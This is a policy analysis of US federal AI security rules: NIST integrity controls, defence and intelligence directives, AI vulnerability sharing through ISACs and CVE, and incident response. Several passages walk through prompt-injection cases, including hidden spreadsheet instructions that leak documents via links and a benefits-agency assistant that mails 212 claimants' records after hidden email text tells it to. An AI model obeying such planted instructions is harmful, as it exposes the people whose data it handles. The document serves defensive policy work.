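Control SI-7 in the NIST catalogue deals with integrity ("SI" stands for System and Information Integrity). Its basic version requires an organisation to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to specified software and information, and to take specified actions when it finds any. NIST leaves each organisation to choose the items and actions, because a payroll office and a missile battery would need different ones.

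The water company from the earlier examples, which uses a model to set its chlorine doses, might fill them in as follows.

1. The engineers list what an attacker could change to alter the dose. The list includes the stored sensor readings used for training, the model's weights, the code that prepares readings for the model, and the file that sets the highest permitted dose.
2. When each day's readings arrive, software computes a fingerprint of the file. With the common SHA-256 method, this is a string of 64 characters. The engineers do the same for the other items on the list whenever someone approves a new version.
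3. The software signs the fingerprints with a digital key and stores them on a separate machine. Nobody who can edit the readings has access to the key, since otherwise an intruder could alter a file and then sign the altered version.
4. Before each retraining, and each time the model starts, the software computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the stored ones.
5. If one doesn't match, retraining stops or the model doesn't load. The plant goes back to dosing by hand, the duty engineer gets an alert, and the software keeps a copy of the altered file for investigators.
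6. Every few months, an engineer changes one reading in a test copy and checks that all this really happens.

An auditor can check each of these steps, for instance by asking for the log of the last test. "Protect training data from tampering" is too vague to audit this way.

The control would catch an intruder who edits last year's readings, as in the poisoning example. It would miss someone who tampers with the sensor itself, because the software would fingerprint the false reading as it arrived. To catch that, the company needs a separate check, such as comparing the sensor with laboratory samples. The control would also not help in the drought, when no file has been altered.

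It also creates work, because somebody has to approve the new weights after each legitimate retraining. If this happens every night, the approver will probably stop checking them. Monthly retraining might be safer for that reason alone, even if the model becomes slightly less accurate between updates.

In NIST's other guidance, the development practices make whoever trains the model responsible for protecting the data, and the catalogue makes whoever owns the system responsible for detecting changes to that data. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) page mentioned a possible mapping between the two documents, "resources pending". Without one, a company that both trains and runs a model has to work out for itself where the duties overlap.

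### Defence: the toolkits and the 2026 strategy

The plan calls for the Defense Department to keep refining its Responsible AI and Generative AI frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits. Responsible AI is the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, traces the approach to ethical principles the department adopted in February 2020. A 2022 implementation plan turned the principles into 64 lines of work.

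The Responsible AI Toolkit is meant to help project teams apply all this. *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), explains how it works. A team labels its project and sees only the questions and tasks that fit. A chart shows who should do each task, who answers for it, who helps, and whom to consult or inform. CDAO called this edition a "Minimum Viable Product", meaning a first version with just enough in it to be useful.

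The *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide*, a July 2025 companion document from the DoD's chief information office, gives detailed security advice. Its tables set out separate security priorities for cybersecurity staff and for the data scientists who build the models. This is probably sensible, since the two groups often know little about each other's work.

The department's AI strategy then changed the meaning of "Responsible AI". In a memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". As GAO describes it, the strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free from usage policies (suppliers' rules on what customers may do with a model) that might limit lawful military applications. The toolkit covered whether a system works reliably and who is accountable for it. These questions are separate from what a supplier allows,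 so a model with no usage restrictions could still obey instructions hidden in an email.

The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and may waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. A project office that thinks the toolkit will cause delay can therefore ask the board to waive it.

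Even so, the department did not abolish the toolkit. Its *Responsible AI* page was still online in September 2026, with a statement that the department deploys only AI that fits the ethical principles. The shortage of staff may be a bigger obstacle to refining the toolkit. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's account, in which officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. So some of the refining that the plan asks for was under way, but it helped keep the council, which was meant to help others use the results, from meeting.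 Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing needs.

### Defence: the duties Congress imposed

Congress passed firmer rules in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025. Because these rules are statutory, the Barrier Removal Board can't waive them.

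In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover protection against model tampering, data leakage, supply chain attacks, attempts to copy a model, and prompt injection, which the plan's security headings don't mention. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Secretary then had until 31 August to send the armed services committees a review of how well the department's existing practices work and of the risks from AI software that staff use without authorisation.

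No such policy was publicly visible by early December 2026. The law does not require publication, so the department may have issued one internally, but contractors and outside researchers can't use it without seeing it.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the U.S. Congress told the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, covering data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. The Secretary must then change the defence purchasing regulations, "or take other similar action", so that contractors have to follow the framework. It would apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department. It must protect source code, weights, training data and testing software as well as the finished model. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national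 security systems, the government's name for its intelligence, military command and weapons computers.

Congress set no deadline for either the framework or the change to the regulations, and asked only for a status update within 180 days. It also told the Secretary to weigh the benefits of security against any slowdown in AI development, so a Secretary who wanted light rules would have a legal argument for them. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), called the section "an important first", but contractors have nothing to comply with until the department writes the framework.

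The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning and counterfeit parts under Section 1512, but they appear in Section 1513 of the statute. The report also summarizes Section 1532, which bars the Defense Department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research. Section 1533 sets up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements and testing procedures.

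These duties may be hard to meet on the strategy's timetable. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, lists a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement" among the strategy's demands, meaning that the newest commercial models must reach users within 30 days of public release. Security testers would have to do most of their work in that month, which is feasible for a fixed list of known attacks but leaves little time for the adaptive attacks that have broken most published defences. But newer models tend to resist prompt injection better, so deploying them quickly is not always bad for security.

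### Intelligence: Directive 505 and its missing standard

For the intelligence agencies, the plan proposes an AI assurance standard under Intelligence Community Directive 505. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates from 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, and Avril Haines, Biden's Director of National Intelligence, signed it. Trump's officials later made technical amendments but left most of it in place.

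The directive requires each intelligence agency to have a chief AI officer, enter its models in a shared registry, track where each model came from, and audit its AI periodically. Each agency must also test for unexpected shifts in performance, continuously or at intervals it chooses. An agency must normally give 30 days' notice before changing a model in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. Unmodified free public tools are exempt from most of these requirements.

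Agencies can also waive the minimum practices for managing risk, provided they report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days.

The directive contains little about hardening a model against attack. Its one rule on "malicious techniques" requires staff to get approval before using them on their agency's own AI, for example in a test. An agency could audit a model, register it and test it for drift without trying to poison it or inject a prompt. An assurance standard could specify which attacks to try, how much effort testers should put in, what failure rate is acceptable and when to test again. Directive 505 already allows the chief AI officer to issue such standards.

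No public evidence shows that ODNI has issued an AI assurance standard. The Federation of American Scientists keeps a list of intelligence directives and the guidance issued under them, and a July 2026 copy had nothing under Directive 505. *AI Ethics*, a page of the intelligence agencies' public AI documents, had no assurance standard that month either, though it included interim guidance on acquiring and using foundation models. ODNI may have issued a classified or internal standard, but that would be of little use to a company trying to learn how to build a product the agencies could accept.

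ODNI based the directive's risk rules on National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden issued in October 2024, and required agencies' risk framework to include the memorandum's restrictions and minimum practices. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". Whoever writes the standard now has to work with a directive that refers to minimum practices the president has withdrawn. Agencies must update their policies, but only after replacement guidance comes out.

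The same memorandum may make ODNI's standard less important. It gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the head of NSA 120 days to write a joint strategy on AI risk and assurance, with guidance that "establishes baseline AI security practices" for both defence and intelligence. Officials also had to submit standard methods for testing AI systems by the same deadline, which fell no later than the end of October 2026. White House officials review both before any publication, so the public might not see them until well after the deadline, even if officials met it. A common baseline would let suppliers prepare one set of evidence for defence and intelligence customers.

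Congress has added its own instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 6603 of the defence act calls for policies on AI testing standards in the intelligence agencies, covering qualities such as performance, safety and trustworthiness. Section 6601 requires the head of the NSA to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

### How binding the rules are

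| Area | Document | Who has to follow it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | NIST's secure development practices | Nobody, unless an agency or contract adopts them | Final since July 2024 |
| Civilian | NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Nobody, unless an agency or contract adopts it | Preliminary draft, with comments under review |
| Civilian | NIST's control overlays | Nobody yet, though agencies must already use the catalogue behind them | Outline for one of five use cases |
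| Civilian and others | Agentic AI guidance from CISA, NSA and allies | Nobody | Issued on 1 May 2026 |
| Defence | Responsible AI Toolkit | No legal force, and the Barrier Removal Board can waive any internal rule to use it | Online in September 2026 |
| Defence | Section 1512 policy | The Secretary must issue it, and it would then cover the whole department | Due on 16 June 2026; none public |
| Defence | Section 1513 framework | The Secretary must write it, and contractors would follow once the purchasing rules change | No deadline; none public |
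| Intelligence | Directive 505 | Intelligence agencies, which can waive parts of it | In place, but the White House has rescinded the memorandum behind its risk rules |
| Intelligence | AI assurance standard | Intelligence agencies, once issued | None public |

On paper, defence has the strongest rules, because a statute backs them and they are meant to cover suppliers. A directive binds the intelligence agencies, but it leaves the security requirements to a standard that no outsider has seen. Civilian agencies have the most detailed public advice but are the least obliged to follow it.

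Critics can argue that voluntary guidance changes little, because companies that already care about security will follow NIST's practices and careless ones will ignore them. Defenders can reply that the government, as a large customer, can write the guidance into its contracts, so suppliers would have to comply or risk losing the work. Other customers may benefit too, since a developer is unlikely to maintain a separate, less secure version of a model for them.

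The government has already used procurement rules to impose security requirements, with mixed results. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) draws lessons for AI from federal cybersecurity procurement rules. Since the end of 2017, defence contractors that handle sensitive information have had to meet a NIST standard with 110 requirements, but for years the Department of Defense largely relied on them to assess themselves. In 2021, the contractor MorseCorp reported a score of 104 out of 110. According to the Justice Department, an outside consultant told the company in 2022 that its score was actually −142, on a scale that goes down to −203, and the company took almost another year to correct the score it had reported. MorseCorp agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle the matter.

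The case supports both sides. The contract made a voluntary standard enforceable, since a company that misreports its compliance can face a fraud claim. But the contract alone did not make the company secure, and for more than two years the department had a score that was wrong by 246 points.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) was supposed to fix this by having outside assessors check many contractors. In Section 1513, Congress told the Secretary to extend the programme to AI as far as feasible. In July 2026 the department halted the next phase, saying it would keep self-assessments but would not require third-party certification as planned (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*). Officials were still reviewing contractors' comments in September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry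 feedback on CMMC reform*). An AI framework attached to CMMC as it stands would again depend on suppliers assessing themselves, and a supplier's claim that its model resists poisoning is harder to check than a claim that it uses multi-factor authentication.

The government can use contracts to impose strict demands on AI suppliers. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance to its acquisition leaders on buying AI that is "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The June memorandum goes further and orders defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. Those policies require AI to be reliable, robust and controllable, so an agency could in principle drop a supplier for persistently insecure products. They also forbid suppliers to keep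 the ability to disable a system that the military depends on, and this ban is much easier to write into a contract than a requirement for robustness.

Civilian purchasing has moved less on security. The White House budget office's April 2025 memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, requires agencies to communicate "clear and specific requirements" when they buy AI. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, later drafted a contract clause titled "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems". Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, listed the clause's main requirements as government ownership of data, a ban on training models with that data, a preference for American systems strict enough to exclude others, and prompt reporting of incidents. None of these would require a developer to harden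 a model against poisoning or prompt injection.

Congress has not settled on mandatory rules. A bipartisan Senate bill from October 2026 would combine new reporting requirements for large AI contractors with voluntary guidance, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

Procurement could therefore make voluntary guidance binding, as the reply argues, but for AI security most of that process has yet to happen. Relying on procurement also makes NIST's slow progress a bigger problem than it looks. Congress told the Secretary to draw on NIST's security publications when writing the defence framework, and a civilian agency that wanted to put AI controls in a contract would probably use them too. Until NIST finishes the overlays for agents, a contracting officer who wants to require them has no agreed text to copy.

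## Sharing warnings about AI vulnerabilities and threats

Some flaws will get past any security requirement, so the White House also wants organisations to warn each other about the flaws and attacks they find. American companies have shared such warnings about ordinary computer security since the late 1990s through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). In a 1998 directive, President Clinton encouraged industries to set them up, and the banking, hospital, power and water industries each have one.

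### How a sharing centre works

Most ISACs are non-profits whose members own or operate infrastructure in a single sector. Staff analysts collect members' reports and turn them into warnings.

Suppose a clerk at a small bank opens a fake invoice that installs spying software. The bank's security team sends its ISAC "indicators" of the attack: the file's fingerprint, the sender's email address and the internet address the software tried to contact. The team leaves out the names of the clerk and any customers. An ISAC analyst compares the indicators with other reports, removes the bank's name if the bank wants to stay anonymous, and sends the indicators to the other members, who can then block the same addresses.

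The analyst also labels the warning under the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention for how widely recipients may share information. A red label restricts the warning to the people who received it directly, amber to those who need it in the recipients' organisations and sometimes their clients, and green to the wider security community. A clear label allows anyone to publish it.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes a DHS programme in which participants connect a server to their security equipment and exchange threat indicators automatically. Companies may contribute, but most indicators come from government agencies.

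### What protects the sender

The bank's lawyers may worry that a report will lead to a lawsuit, or that journalists will obtain it through a public records request. Congress addressed these fears in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies that follow its terms from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over the sharing, and it exempts their reports from federal and state disclosure laws. It does not protect the bank from a lawsuit over the break-in itself.

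In return, the U.S. Code requires the sender to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. This rule protects individuals. ISACs also withhold the reporting company's name, but by custom.

A company may also lose its protection from lawsuits if it reports to an agency other than CISA. CISA's *NonFederal Entity Sharing Guidance April 2024 Update* (2024) describes the agency as the government's civilian interface for this kind of sharing. AI developers could easily report to the wrong agency, because their usual government contact is NIST's CAISI.

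The act does not mention AI. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat intelligence, said the act's definitions could arguably cover much of what is needed for AI. He still wanted Congress to add terms such as "distillation attacks", in which someone copies a model by training another model on its answers.

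Congress first has to keep the act in force. Its ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and after a lapse of about six weeks Congress renewed it only for short periods. The latest extension expires on 11 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked any long renewal that lacks an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

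Daniel told Roll Call that existing sharing had not changed much, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That would be a particular problem for a new AI centre, which would start with no members.

### The AI-ISAC

The White House's proposed AI-ISAC would cover a technology instead of a sector. When a hospital finds a flaw in a language model, the health ISAC can warn other hospitals, but a bank or a water company may be using the same model inside a different product. An AI-ISAC could warn all of them and include the model's developer in the discussion.

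DHS had not publicly launched the centre by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan came out. The last detailed official update came on 3 February 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, called the proposal "a pre-decisional memo" that day and knew of no timeline. Officials were still weighing how to divide leadership between government and industry, and wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen also said the administration was "absolutely committed" to supporting the industry and fostering information sharing.

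The administration moved much faster on a related project. The June 2026 executive order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. By mid-July the clearinghouse had been set up as Gold Eagle, and the White House (2026) announced that it had begun receiving and ranking reports. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), Gold Eagle's members include AI developers and providers of essential services, who share vulnerabilities found by advanced AI systems and try not to duplicate each other's work.

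Unlike the AI-ISAC, Gold Eagle deals mainly with flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. If an AI system discovers a bug in a hospital's database, the report belongs with Gold Eagle. A flaw in the hospital's language model is a poorer fit, since Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse that coordinates scanning and distributes patches.

Another proposal would make AI its own critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered an August report that urged the government to do this. AI developers would then have a place in the existing sector system, and an AI-ISAC could serve them much as the health ISAC serves hospitals.

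### CISA's playbook for reporting AI incidents

Until an AI-ISAC exists, companies can follow the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and other governments, published it on 14 January 2025, six days before Trump took office. This playbook is separate from the incident response playbooks that CISA would revise under the plan.

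The JCDC developed it through two exercises. In June 2024, more than 50 specialists from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Virginia and spent four hours working through a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system. That September, the company Scale AI hosted the second exercise in San Francisco, which involved an AI system in financial services. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists the aims, which included examining how companies respond to a "multistage AI incident" and finding weaknesses in industry and government response plans.

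Both were tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through what they would do. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not whether a company could find the poisoned records in its training data.

The playbook encourages companies to share suspicious activity and new attack methods before any harm occurs. After an incident, or on finding a vulnerability, a company should report:

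- what happened, when, and how staff noticed it
- which models, data and other systems it affected
- technical traces, such as logs and internet addresses
- how serious the effects are and who has suffered them
- what the company has done in response
- how far CISA may pass the information on, using the traffic light labels

CISA staff then check the report, compare it with others and decide who else needs to know. They may alert other likely victims, work with the supplier on a fix, brief foreign partners or publish an advisory.

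The playbook is voluntary. It defines an incident in terms of unauthorised threats to a system's security, so it offers little to a company whose model simply malfunctions. CISA also needs enough staff to follow the procedure. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts over the past year, and attributed this to reduced staff and funding.

### Executive Order 14306

Trump signed Executive Order 14306 on 6 June 2025, amending a cybersecurity order that Biden had issued that January. The order gave the heads of the Defense Department, DHS and ODNI until 1 November 2025 to "incorporate management of AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" into their agencies' existing procedures, including those for tracking, responding to and reporting incidents (Federal Register, 2025). The agencies also had to share indicators of compromise for AI systems.

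An agency that keeps a list of known flaws in its software would include flaws in its AI systems and make someone responsible for dealing with each. Sharing indicators is harder. The fingerprint of a poisoned data file works much like that of any malicious file, but the indicator for a prompt injection might be the text of the planted instruction, which an attacker can reword in seconds.

The order does not define "AI software vulnerabilities". A bug in the program that loads a model clearly qualifies, but officials could disagree about whether a model's tendency to follow instructions in hidden text does too. The order also exempts national security systems and other systems that defence or intelligence officials classify as having a "debilitating impact", so two of the three agencies need not apply it to many of their most sensitive systems.

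There is no clear public sign that the agencies met the deadline. The deadline fell during a government shutdown, while the 2015 information-sharing act had lapsed. The order does not require the agencies to publish anything, so they may have changed their procedures without announcing it. The absence of an AI-ISAC is little evidence either way, since the order concerns the agencies' existing processes.

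### Following one report through the system

Suppose a researcher, Ms Patel, finds a flaw in a widely used language model. If a spreadsheet has instructions in a hidden column, the model sometimes copies text from the user's other documents into a web link in its answer. Some products load such links automatically, which sends the text to whoever owns the web address. Hundreds of companies have built products on this model, including an assistant for hospital staff. Ms Patel's report would typically go through these steps.

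1. She writes to the model's developer, which tries to reproduce the leak.
2. If the developer doesn't respond, or many other companies are affected, she can ask CISA or the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to contact them and agree on a publication date.
3. An organisation authorised by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme decides whether to give the flaw a number. CVE is the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and its numbers let everyone refer to a flaw by the same name.
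4. NIST may add a severity score and a list of affected products to its own database. Companies' scanning software compares such lists with what they have installed.
5. ISACs pass the warning to their members.

The first difficulty is that the model doesn't behave the same way every time. Say the leak occurs in 12 of Ms Patel's 200 attempts, or 6%. If the developer's engineer tries it 20 times, the chance of seeing no leak at all is

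0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29

so there is a 29% chance that the engineer finds nothing and perhaps closes the report. Proving a repair is more work. To be 95% confident that the leak now occurs less than once in 1,000 attempts, the engineer needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a leak. Even that covers only the kinds of spreadsheet in the test. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) makes statistical validity one of the main differences between reports about models and reports about ordinary software.

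A CVE entry normally lists the affected versions, so that customers know whether to install an update. The hospital's model runs on the developer's computers, so the hospital has no copy to update, and a scanner there would find nothing to compare with the entry. The developer may also change the model without changing its name. Models with downloadable weights do have versions, but other companies may have fine-tuned and renamed their copies, so a scanner might not recognise them.

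The same model may also be used in many products, and a flaw may affect only some of them. If one product loads web links automatically and another blocks them, the model may leak data only in the first. A single entry for the model would alarm customers who are safe. Separate entries for each product would be more accurate, but someone would have to test hundreds of products, and suppliers don't always disclose which model they use.

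The catalogue can still work for a flaw in one product. In 2025 Microsoft published an entry, CVE-2025-32711, for a flaw that the firm Aim Security had found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A specially written email could make the assistant leak data. Microsoft ran the service and could fix the flaw centrally, so customers didn't have to install anything.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVE should stay within these limits. It says the catalogue is for "discrete, fixable weaknesses", and that entries should be for the applications and software frameworks around a model. It argues that machine learning models in general are susceptible to poisoning and data extraction, so an entry for one model would give defenders no new information. On this view, Ms Patel should report each product that loads the links.

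Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* makes a similar observation, that poisoning and similar attacks fall outside CVE, but concludes that AI needs better arrangements for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Both companies have a commercial interest, since NVIDIA would have to answer for entries against its own models and Palo Alto Networks sells AI security products. NVIDIA's rule would keep the catalogue tidy but leave a hospital with nowhere to look up whether one model leaks far more often than another. Prompt injection tests have found large differences of that kind.

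The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) record gaps in how catalogue entries identify products and how the programme assigns numbers, but no clear consensus on the scope of broader changes. The programme's pilot for researchers at leading AI companies concerns flaws that their models find in other software.

Those discoveries add to an already heavy workload. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted an average of 174 new entries a day in early 2026, up from 132 in 2025, and forecast about 70,000 for the year. NIST now adds details to only some entries, so even if Ms Patel's flaw gets a number, its entry may lack the information that hospitals need.

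### Existing channels or a separate one

Soon after the plan came out, IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued against creating a new centre for AI threats. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's own centre, has an interest in the outcome, but there are good reasons to agree with it. Existing centres have members who trust them with embarrassing information, and that trust takes years to build. A water company with one security employee is unlikely to follow a second stream of warnings. On the first day of an incident, the company may not know whether its AI system is the cause, so it wouldn't know which centre to call.

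Executive Order 14306 also favours existing procedures. One action in the White House's plan proposes a new centre, while another proposes using existing channels to share federal agencies' knowledge of AI vulnerabilities.

The main argument for a separate channel is expertise. An analyst who is used to malicious files and internet addresses may not know what to do with a leak that happens 6% of the time. Most sector centres can't afford a specialist in language models, and it would be wasteful for each to investigate the same model. A separate channel could also accept reports that are not about security. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes its own process partly because problems such as bias often don't count as vulnerabilities. However, the 2015 act might not protect companies that submit such reports, because it covers information about cybersecurity threats.

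DHS could set up a small team to investigate AI reports and send its findings through the sector ISACs, since the arguments for existing channels are mostly about delivering warnings and those for a new one are mostly about analysing them. This would also address Andersen's concern about duplication. The team would still need to know which products use which models. Otherwise, it could confirm Ms Patel's leak but not know which hospitals to warn.

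## Fitting AI into federal incident response

Some attacks will succeed even when agencies are warned, and the White House wants the government's existing response procedures to cover AI. For civilian agencies, those procedures come mainly from CISA's playbooks and NIST's general guidance on incident response.

### CISA's two playbooks

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) set out one procedure for incidents and another for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. President Biden ordered the playbooks in May 2021, and CISA published them that November. They apply to civilian agencies and to contractors that run systems for those agencies, but not to classified or national security systems.

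CISA's incident playbook covers confirmed malicious activity that might amount to a "major incident", one likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health. The playbook's phases follow NIST's 2012 guidance. The last column of the table gives the matching parts of NIST's newer guidance, which is explained below.

| CISA's phase | What the agency does | NIST's 2025 functions |
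|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Names an incident manager, gathers logs in one place, records what normal activity looks like, trains staff | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Reports to CISA, preserves evidence, works out how the attacker got in and how far they went | Detect |
| Containment | Isolates affected systems, blocks the attacker's addresses, changes passwords and keys | Respond, Recover |
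| Eradication and recovery | Removes what the attacker left behind, rebuilds and tests systems, then reconnects them | Respond, Recover |
| Post-incident activities | Writes a final report, fixes gaps in monitoring, reviews how the response went | Identify (its "Improvement" category) |

An agency must notify CISA within an hour of determining that it has an incident. CISA replies within another hour with a tracking number and a risk rating. Responders don't always move through the phases in order, since new signs of the attacker during containment send them back to analysis. At the end, the agency submits a completed checklist, and CISA can demand further work before it closes the case.

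The vulnerability playbook has four steps: learn of a flaw that attackers are using, check whether the agency's systems have it, fix it, and report. The usual fix is a patch. If there is no patch, CISA suggests limiting access to the system, isolating it or changing its configuration. If the agency finds that someone has exploited the flaw on its systems, it moves to the incident playbook.

This second playbook is out of date even apart from AI. It relies on a CISA directive about known exploited flaws, which CISA (2026) updated with a new directive in June. Agencies must now fix high-risk flaws quickly and may put off lower-risk ones.

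### NIST's newer guidance

In April 2025 NIST replaced the 2012 guidance behind CISA's phases with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which explains why. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare and organisations usually recovered within a day or two, so a separate team could deal with each one and then prepare for the next. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

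The new edition, SP 800-61 revision 3, therefore spreads the work over the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Under Govern, leaders set policy and decide who is responsible for what. Identify means understanding the organisation's systems and risks, and Protect means putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover make up incident response itself. Staff pass on lessons as they learn them, without waiting for a final review.

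NIST also dropped most of the detailed instructions, because techniques change too quickly and vary too much between organisations for one publication to cover. Nelson and colleagues refer readers to CISA's playbooks for examples. Federal responders who want specific steps therefore still depend on a CISA document based on guidance that NIST has replaced. The playbooks remain compatible with NIST's new guidance, which lets organisations use whichever incident response life cycle suits them.

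The new edition covers incidents of every kind and mentions AI, along with privacy and safety, among the risks that should inform decisions during an incident. Two of its general recommendations matter more for AI systems. An organisation's policy should specify who has the authority to disconnect or shut down technology, and its contracts should specify what an outside provider may do in an emergency, such as deactivating a service immediately.

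### What the plan would change

The plan's requirement that security chiefs consult their agency's Chief AI Officer, its senior privacy official, CAISI and others is only partly new. White House budget office rules that CISA cites already require an agency to involve its chief information officer, its security chief and the owner of the affected system when deciding whether an incident is major. If personal data has leaked, the senior privacy official takes part too.

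The Action Plan would add the Chief AI Officer and CAISI to federal incident response. A Chief AI Officer should know which AI systems the agency runs and what work depends on them. CAISI's staff may recognise odd behaviour from their own tests or know whom to call at the developer.

The White House did not say when the consultation should happen during an incident. A security chief with one hour to notify CISA may well see several extra phone calls as a distraction. A revised playbook could let responders take urgent steps first and consult on the rest. Consultation also does not settle who decides when the officials disagree about turning a service off.

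Agencies would then update their own playbooks to match CISA's. There was no public sign of a revised CISA edition by early December 2026. CISA may be drafting one, though DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that it was still rebuilding after staffing cuts. An agency can add AI to its own playbook sooner.

The White House also did not explain what AI-related additions it had in mind for response teams' fly-away kits. These could be equipment for investigating AI systems, or AI tools that help responders investigate any incident.

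Equipment for investigating AI would be most useful where the model runs on site, as it might at a water plant or on an isolated network. Responders would probably need enough storage to copy the model and a machine that can run the copy offline. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but running it takes more memory than most laptops have. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, a travelling team has little to collect, and the agency's contract with the supplier matters more than the team's equipment.

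Responders could use a language model to read a week of logs in minutes, but their model, too, may follow an instruction planted in the evidence. It should therefore be unable to send anything out or alter the evidence.

### One case: before the attack

Suppose a federal benefits agency gives its caseworkers an AI document assistant. It reads incoming emails and attachments, searches case files and sends routine replies from the caseworker's mailbox. The model runs on a supplier's computers.

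One Tuesday, someone posing as a claimant emails a caseworker, Mr Reyes. The email contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to collect the records of recent claimants and attach them to its reply. The assistant does so, and the attacker receives the names, bank details and medical histories of 212 people. Mr Reyes notices the reply in his sent folder on Thursday.

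If the agency followed CISA's preparation phase, it already has an incident manager, central logs and secure storage for evidence, all of which are useful here. The mail server still has the attacker's email, and the database has a record of the assistant's account opening 212 files.

The agency probably doesn't have a log of what the model read and did. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026, drew on the work of the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents. Those customers often lacked records of prompts and answers, the history of model versions, and traces of an agent's decisions. "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist," Saul wrote. The presentation doesn't include figures on how often records are missing, and Amazon sells log storage, but the point is hard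 to dispute.

The drawback of such logs is that they would hold a second copy of every medical record the assistant reads, which an attacker could steal instead. Saul advises keeping them for at least as long as the organisation usually takes to notice an incident. The agency's privacy official should have a say in this, so consulting that official during preparation may help more than calling on the day of the leak.

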